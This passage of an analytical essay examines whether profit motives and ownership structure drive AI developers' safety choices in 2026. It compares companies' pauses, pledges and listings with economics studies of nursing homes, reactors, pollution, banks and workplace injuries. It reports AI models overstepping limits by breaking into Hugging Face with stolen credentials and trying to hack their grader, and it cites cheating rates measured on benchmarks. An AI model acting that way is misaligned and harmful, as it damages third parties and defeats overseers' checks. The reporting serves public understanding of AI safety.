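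Training methods may explain some of the differences between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by models in its own tests, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour and that raw capability is not the only cause. OpenAI and Anthropic may have put more work into preventing cheating across all their models. Corporate structure could still have an indirect effect, because a company's priorities influence how much it spends on better training.

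Even two tests of cheating can rank the developers differently. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with the lowest score, 11%. Meta, an ordinary listed company, came second with 39%, while Gemini scored 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

Safeguards against misuse fit the reformers' expectations better. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no method that cost less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

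Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest in these results. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and OpenAI's models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

### Why the ranking cannot isolate structure

Even perfect tests would not show whether corporate structure caused the differences between developers. Anthropic's founders created a trust because they were already worried about dangerous AI, and they hired people who shared that worry. They might have trained equally careful models in an ordinary company. The developers also differ in size, age and customers, and there are too few of them to separate these influences. Anthropic is the only one with a mission trust and OpenAI the only one under a nonprofit, so any effect of either structure cannot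 be distinguished from the effects of the company's other characteristics.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of them made their promises depend on what competitors do. The companies retreated whether they had a trust, a nonprofit or ordinary shareholders behind them, which suggests that competition mattered more than differences in ownership.

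## What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 when caution cost money

According to the strong version of the incentive argument, profit decides what AI developers do, so a company will refuse caution that costs it a lot of money, or abandon it once the cost becomes clear. According to the weak version, investors only make a company less careful than it would otherwise be, and it may still sometimes accept a large cost. An expensive act of restraint is evidence against the strong version but not the weak one, because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without investors.

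Anthropic and OpenAI had to choose between caution and money several times in 2026. They gave reasons for most of these choices, and critics usually offered less flattering ones.

### A weaker promise and a withheld model

In February, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to halt or withhold a model if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. Murgia, in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, reports that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral pledges. It now promises to hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

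This fits the strong version well. Anthropic dropped an obligation that might later have cost it a lot of money, and kept the part that applies when it is ahead and has fewer customers to lose. But a nonprofit that feared careless rivals would want the same exception, so the change doesn't show whether money or rivalry motivated it.

Anthropic accepted a loss in the same month. The Trump administration publicly cut ties with the company after it refused to drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon also designated it a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated later efforts to reach an agreement, which may have limited how far its executives could compromise.

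In April, Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The lost revenue is harder to see, since Anthropic projected revenue of $11.5 billion for the second quarter, while OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Targets Public Market Debut By 2027*.

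Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and waiting cost relatively little for a company that believed it was ahead. Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO at the start of June and put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release that month. The title of a Tech Trenches blog post from the same month, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, implies that Anthropic was cautious only when it could afford to be. However, Anthropic had added safeguards before the release, and FAR.AI found in tests that breaking them took considerable resources. The blog post's explanation fits the June release better than it fits Anthropic's conduct in the previous four months.

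### OpenAI's pauses after a break-in

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, OpenAI said that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around the same time, according to TheWrap. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

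OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Two months later, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion at the end of September and was about the same at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal goal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The halted rollout may explain some of the shortfall, although OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also had a mixed reception.

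A company that cared only about money might have ordered the same pauses. Hugging Face could trace the break-in to OpenAI, and OpenAI could pay for the damage, so this was the kind of harm that liability deters best. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced that outside researchers would evaluate its models. OpenAI's conduct after the break-in therefore shows that it will spend money on caution once carelessness has become expensive, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would handle a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

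### The listing that OpenAI put off

Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so, "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

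Altman's safety reason is plausible, because a listing can make restraint harder. But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 since June, when the New York Times reported that a top consideration was SpaceX's IPO, after which the shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets. In August, before Altman gave the safety reason, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing by 2027, or earlier if growth picked up.

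Postponing its listing probably didn't cost OpenAI much either. The company was already likely to wait when it cited safety, and it had raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover more than two and a half years of cash burn at the 2026 rate. Anthropic, which had a similar choice and more cash, went ahead with its own listing ten weeks later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay

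On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused the two companies of developing more capable systems irresponsibly. He probably gave up millions of dollars of equity by leaving. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns.

Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that the models that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a coordinated group and had even tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

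He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The others would require its rivals to slow down too, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also conceded the critics' point that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised similar access for evaluators, and that Musk replied "Dario is right".

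Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models that autumn. Amodei had not promised to stop, but the essay by itself cost Anthropic little. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, developers want to protect their intellectual property and are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

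Anthropic's competitive position is a weaker explanation for the timing of Amodei's essay than it looks. A company that has fallen behind gains from a rule that slows everyone, and thezvi notes in discussing the prospectus that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. But when Amodei published the essay, Anthropic must have known it was about to release Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available at the time.

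### Researchers who can make caution pay

Another explanation, from Curi, is that the companies need to keep the best researchers, many of whom want tighter safety rules. These researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to retain them. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised. OpenAI says its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology.

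If Curi is right, the financial incentive partly reverses. Losing a team of researchers could cost a developer more than delaying a model, so even a chief executive who cared only about the share price would sometimes delay. But the same researchers hold stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power to bring back Altman. Their influence also has limits. OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

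### Anthropic's six-week delay

Criticism of Anthropic peaked around its listing. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision.

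On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

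Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a plan for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, it had also delayed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

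Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The six-week delay could use up a large part of any lead, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out. The financial cost is uncertain. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, it would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion about $5 billion at the rate in Gan's race model. Losing customers to a rival would add to that.

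Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, adding roughly $260 billion to its value, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise doesn't show that caution was profitable, because the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. Investors also already knew about the delay from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October.

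Tech Trenches, which gives the most sceptical account of the delay, emphasises that Anthropic first disclosed it to investors as a risk and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Products that bring in revenue immediately still came out on time, including Claude Fable 5.2, which was released ten days before the listing.

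But the prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. Companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The disclosure also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before its IPO, when it had the strongest reason to impress investors. The strong version of the claim that financial incentives drive risk-taking would predict no delay at that point.

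The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, so Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he thinks everyone should adopt. The weak version predicts this gap, but a developer with no interest in profit would also choose a shorter wait if it feared that a longer one would let someone worse take the lead.

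### OpenAI's new measure of success

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Three days later, Brockman sent staff a memo about preparing to be a public company. He told them to expect "increasing scrutiny" and wrote that revenue would replace the number of weekly users as the most important business measure, with "time-discounted revenue" as OpenAI's "north star" (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

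Time-discounted revenue values money expected next year less than the same amount today. By this measure, a delayed release is a loss even if every customer waits for it. Staff judged by this measure have a reason to dislike delay that they didn't have when their target was the number of users.

Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", and said OpenAI would "thread safety and security through everything we do". The memo is good evidence that preparing for a listing changes what a company measures, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has released anything it should have held back. OpenAI was also missing its revenue targets, and a nonprofit with the same computing bills would have been thinking hard about revenue too.

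### One motive for haste and for delay

Critics often attribute the companies' haste to their financial interests. Many also attribute the calls for a slowdown to financial interests, but they disagree about how anyone would profit from one.

Some see the warnings as advertising, since an AI capable enough to threaten humanity would also be capable of office work. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a pre-IPO marketing ploy among the common interpretations of Amodei's September essay. Tech Trenches compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its product launches and fundraising, and finds that each warning came close to one of them. But Anthropic had a launch or a financial milestone in April, June, September, October and twice in November, so almost any warning would have fallen near one.

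Others think the companies want rules that keep out competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti himself thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". By September 2026, he was arguing in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) that the calls for a slowdown had more to do with business models than with AI models, since spending billions on ever more capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

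A third group, made up of chatbot subscribers, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less without losing customers to the others. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

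These theories conflict because collusion requires a real slowdown, whereas if the warnings are advertising, the slowdown is mostly talk and the companies go on racing. A critic who accepts both theories can explain anything the companies do, and so cannot predict what they will do next.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks Anthropic's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or cynical. Sincere leaders would delay a model with a probability of 60%, and cynical ones with a probability of 20%. The observer should then raise the probability that the leaders are sincere from 50% to 75% if Anthropic delays, and lower it to 33% if it doesn't. To dismiss a delay as evidence of sincerity, a critic would have to claim that cynical leaders were also 60% likely to delay. But then a refusal to delay wouldn't be evidence of cynicism either.

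A selfish motive wouldn't make a slowdown harmful, either. In Gan's model, the laboratories are purely selfish, and a common limit still makes a catastrophe much less likely. Someone deciding whether to support such a limit needs to know what it would do, and the motives of the companies that asked for it are only a clue to that.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to settle the question of sincerity with three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

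He first points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Others gave up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked $2 million of equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

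This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the concern about AI. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because an executive can repeat a true warning for selfish reasons. Coxon was clearly sincere, since he gave up a fortune, but he believed Anthropic was "gambling with our lives", so his case also counts against the company.

Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders had the same fears before they had these companies. In 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate on safety. He is very unlikely to have said these things to prepare for an IPO in 2026.

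But Amodei's long record doesn't explain why he waited until September 2026 to call for a slowdown. He had rejected the idea in 2023, and says he changed his mind because models are now advanced enough for researchers to learn from them during the extra time. That is reasonable, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave him a new reason, but his company was also about to go public. Investors may also prefer founders whose sincere beliefs suit the business.

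Alexander repeats a story from the New Yorker that complicates the argument about profit. In 2017, OpenAI's ethics adviser, Page Hedley, suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" OpenAI was still a charity with no shareholders, so the desire to win and the need for money to do it came before the equity.

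The third argument is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". Companies that call their product dangerous do invite regulation, lawsuits and resignations, and Anthropic's caution lost it the goodwill of the White House. But companies sometimes do foolish things, and Anthropic went public at around $1.5 trillion after years of such warnings, so the warnings evidently have not frightened investors away.

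Alexander makes a convincing case that the leaders believe what they say about the danger. He does not try to show that their beliefs control what their companies do. People who sincerely fear AI may still find reasons to release a profitable model. Speaking to Murgia, one former Anthropic researcher attributed the race to "hubris" and the fear that "the next guy will do it even worse", neither of which requires greed or insincerity. According to thezvi, Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company in the short term.

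### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations are useful only if their supporters say in advance what would count against them. The table gives a possible test for each.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit decides | Anthropic begins training in January with its safety work unfinished, because a rival has overtaken it | It extends the delay while losing customers |
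| The warnings are advertising | The company stops warning when this starts to hurt sales | It goes on warning although sales fall |
| The companies want to keep out rivals | They lobby for costs that burden newcomers, and for loose limits on themselves | They support limits that bind the leaders first |
| The companies are colluding | Private messages in which they agree on release dates | Each slows down without knowing what the others will do |
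| Researchers force the companies to be careful | Caution fades once researchers are easier to replace | Executives delay a model that most researchers want to release |
| Fear of worse rivals drives the haste | Companies support a rule that binds everyone, and slow down under it | They try to weaken that rule |

The last test matters most for the argument about profit. If a company resisted a rule that bound every competitor, it could no longer use the excuse that someone worse might win, and its remaining reason would probably be money. There is already a little evidence of this kind. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have asked a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill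 would also have overridden some state safety rules.

Six weeks later, Amodei called for regulators with the power to block training, and said states should generally be free to go further than federal law. The leaked draft suggests Anthropic asked for less in private than in public. It doesn't support the theory about keeping out rivals, since such a weak law would hardly burden them. Anthropic may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. Two days after the report, one of its policy staff said Anthropic would change the language on state rules.

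The strong version will face a test in January. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Outsiders could judge that decision only if Anthropic published its criteria beforehand and let its evaluators confirm the dates and results. A long extension after a competitor had taken the lead would be the most informative outcome, because Anthropic's February policy would no longer require it to wait. Starting training on time would be harder to interpret, since the safety work might be finished.

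Testing the weak version requires comparing many companies that do similar dangerous work under different owners, so a single company's decision is not enough.

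## What happened to safety when ownership or liability changed in other industries

There are too few AI developers to measure how ownership affects safety. Other industries have hundreds or thousands of similar workplaces, and some changed owners or gained protection from liability while others did not. Economists have used these changes to study deaths in nursing homes, malfunctions at nuclear plants, pollution from factories, losses at banks and injuries at work.

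The effect of new ownership is hard to measure mainly because companies that change owners differ from those that don't. Investors tend to buy nursing homes that already have poor ratings, for example, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute old problems to the new owners. Most of these studies therefore compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall from 7 to 6 per 100 workers at workplaces with new owners, and from 7 to 6.5 at similar workplaces that keep their old ones. The estimated effect of new ownership is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 0.5 per 100 workers. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sale, but researchers can check only whether their trends matched before it.

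### Owners with more to gain

Private equity funds buy whole companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually sell them within three to seven years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the profit, so they have an unusually strong incentive to raise a company's value quickly.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes, including 1,674 that private equity funds bought in 128 deals. It follows 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, and compares each purchased home before and after the sale with for-profit homes that had other owners.

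In this plain comparison, deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by only about 2%. But the homes began to admit healthier patients after the funds bought them, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distances from each patient's address to the nearest private equity home and to the nearest other home. Many patients choose a home because it is close, and those who lived nearer to a private equity home were about as old and as ill as the others. Distance therefore works rather like a lottery that sends some patients to private equity homes. With this method, Gupta and colleagues estimate that deaths rose by 11%, or about two more deaths per 100 patients, which amounted to 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

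Changes in staffing help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient, while registered nurses, whose numbers regulators watch closely, spent about 10% more. The homes' compliance with care standards also got worse, and the decline came entirely from homes that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare. Medicare pays a set amount per day whatever the quality of care, and earlier research found that patients respond little, if at all, to published ratings. An owner can therefore spend less on care and lose hardly any income.

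The 11% figure describes patients who go to a home because it is nearby, and they may be more vulnerable than patients who shop around. Further analysis suggested a similar increase for the average patient, but no harm, and perhaps a small benefit, for some. The funds might also have picked homes that were about to change anyway. Private equity brings debt as well as a stronger profit motive. Interest payments at the homes rose by more than 200%, and quality fell most at homes with large financial liabilities, so the study doesn't show how much of the harm came from the profit motive alone.

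Nuclear power provides the main evidence on the other side. When many American states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to earn more.

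*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares nuclear reactors that utilities sold with ones they kept, adjusting for differences in technology and size. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes, which indicate a malfunction. Regulators took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. These measures improved even though output rose by 10 percentage points and running a reactor for more hours gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

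Hausman attributes this to the profit an owner loses when an accident shuts a plant down. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it earns a large profit every hour it runs. An accident that shuts it down for weeks therefore costs the owner far more than the repairs. Utilities with regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown, so they had less reason to improve their maintenance.

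The improvement in safety is less certain than the rise in output, because accidents and malfunctions are rare and the estimates are therefore imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on safety. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. A separate replication, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), also found the increase in output. The most cautious conclusion is that a stronger profit motive made the plants more productive without making them measurably less safe.

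### Owners with less to lose

A change in liability is easier to interpret than a sale, because the same people keep running the company and only the cost of causing harm changes. Two studies examine such changes, which happened more than a century apart.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) is based on *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to charge some parent companies for their subsidiaries' pollution. Federal law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst ones. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts had to decide whether its parent should. Before the ruling, appeals courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, and in others if it merely could have. Courts elsewhere usually required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance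 to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests, which gave parents in the stricter regions protection that parents elsewhere already had.

The sample covers 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. Across the two groups of regions, Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, but did not produce more goods or employ more people.

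The pattern of pollution fits the theory that limited liability encourages risk. Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries in weak financial health, which were the most likely to leave bills unpaid. It also rose more when the parent was close to financial distress, or when its executives' pay rewarded volatility in the share price. Investors seem to have recognized the ruling's value to parent companies, since the shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

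One weakness is that companies report their own emissions, although the government audits them and can fine them for false reports. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the result depends on a minority of plants. The main measure counts pounds of waste, not damage to health.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when states were passing laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied to new marriages, so a banker who married after one took effect had less to lose if his bank failed than a colleague who had married earlier, even if they worked in the same state in the same year.

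Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married after the law were probably younger on average, and younger managers might take more risks anyway. But the effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which age alone would not explain.

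Making people liable could also discourage useful risks. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran tested this using data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which required a large investment, in counties with more banking capital. Whether the local bank presidents had married before or after a law that affected how much they had to lose made no difference. On this evidence, bankers with more to lose avoided bad loans without preventing firms from investing in new machinery, although steam was much better understood in 1870 than advanced AI is now.

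### Leaving the stock market

When private equity funds buy a listed company, its shares stop trading and its managers no longer answer to public shareholders. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined 395 workplaces belonging to 114 listed American companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

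Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, compared with the matched workplaces. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth, when the study's data end. Employers count their own injuries, so they might just have reported fewer. But government inspectors also found fewer violations on unannounced visits, and the probability of a serious violation fell by more than a fifth.

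Injuries may have fallen after buyouts of listed companies because the companies no longer faced pressure from the stock market. Spending on safety lowers earnings now but saves money later, and a listed company may worry too much about its next results to spend enough. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that a fund sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Consistent with this explanation, injuries fell more at companies that many stock analysts had followed. Injuries did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample contained only 108 workplaces.

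In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the fall in injuries to relief from short-term market pressure, but in the later version they call any such conclusion speculative. Listed and private companies differ in many other ways, and funds do not choose their targets at random. The new owners also collected more data and watched operations more closely, which could have made the workplaces safer even without relief from market pressure.

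Akey and Appel found that pollution rose more at plants whose parent companies were listed, which gives the explanation a little support. They suggest this may be because listed companies make more use of shares in executives' pay. If so, a private company that pays its staff mostly in shares could have the same problem.

### When safety pays the owner

Private equity ownership made nursing homes deadlier but workplaces safer. The funds had the same profit motive in both cases, so its strength can't explain the difference. A better explanation is how much the harm costs the owner.

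| Change | People at risk | Cost of harm to the owner | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity buys nursing homes | Patients | Low, because Medicare pays by the day | Deaths rose 11% |
| Independent producers buy reactors | Workers and neighbours | High, because an idle reactor earns nothing | Safety no worse, perhaps better |
| A court protects parent companies | People near the plants | Lower than before | Ground pollution rose 5% to 9% |
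| Laws protect newly married bankers | Creditors and shareholders | Lower than before | Riskier loans and larger losses |
| Private equity buys listed companies | Employees | Fairly high, through lost work, fines and insurance | Injuries fell 11% to 15% |

When a worker is injured, production stops and the employer may also face a fine, a lawsuit and higher insurance premiums, so an owner who wants more profit has a reason to prevent injuries. A nursing home loses much less when a patient dies after poor care. Gupta and colleagues expect that nursing homes owned by private equity firms would behave differently if Medicare's payments rewarded good patient outcomes more.

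A strong profit motive therefore seems to strengthen whatever incentives the owner already has. It should improve safety if three conditions hold: the harm interrupts the owner's income or leads to a bill, the bill arrives while the owner can still pay it, and someone notices the harm and can trace its source. Regulators often create these conditions. Hausman emphasises that her result depends on a strict nuclear regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might disappear under weaker rules.

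Financial weakness made safety worse in several of these industries. Pollution rose most at subsidiaries and parents in financial trouble, and care declined most at nursing homes with heavy liabilities. Injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt, though that estimate is imprecise. Hausman warns that an owner who expects to close a nuclear plant soon may skip repairs, because little future profit is left to protect. This suggests watching AI developers for falling revenue and large fixed payments, as well as looking at the type of shares they issue.

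### What applies to AI developers

Nuclear plants are a helpful comparison for AI models already in service. A developer whose model leaks customers' data or breaks into another company may have to withdraw it and lose the income, so more competition for profit could make the developer more careful, as it may have done for reactor owners. But the reactors were already built, and safety usually meant keeping them running. For a developer deciding whether to release a new model, safety may mean keeping it off the market. Caution then reduces revenue instead of protecting it, so Hausman's explanation for the reactors' good safety record doesn't apply.

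The nuclear regulator could also close a plant before a disaster. Amodei has called for regulators with similar power over AI training. Until developers face such a regulator, the nuclear result is weak evidence that their financial interests will lead them to act safely.

The liability studies apply better to AI developers, because people in two very different businesses took more risk when they stood to lose less. Akey and Appel also found the effect where theory predicts it, among companies that might be unable to pay. There is no obvious reason why AI developers would be immune. But these studies measure what happens when costs of ordinary size shift from one party to another. If a catastrophe were too large for any developer to pay for, the owners would already have the kind of protection that parent companies gained in 1998, whatever the courts decided.

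The buyout study has some bearing on Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans for one. If leaving the stock market made companies safer, joining it might make them less safe. Altman's comment that he preferred to do OpenAI's safety work as a private company is consistent with this. But the companies in the study went from public to private, and their new owners took full control and changed how they operated. Anthropic's founders kept voting control when it listed, so market pressure reaches them mainly through the share price, and the study doesn't measure that effect separately.

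None of the five studies tests what happens when a company has no shareholders. Gupta and colleagues left nonprofit nursing homes out of their comparison because such homes may have aims besides profit. The studies compare stronger and weaker financial incentives, and they support the modest claim that these incentives affect safety. They give much less support to the claim that profit is the deciding factor, because the measured effects are mostly around a tenth and go in both directions. An effect of that size could still matter a great deal when the possible harm is large. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, raising that chance by a tenth, to 1.1%, would add $50 billion to the expected damage.

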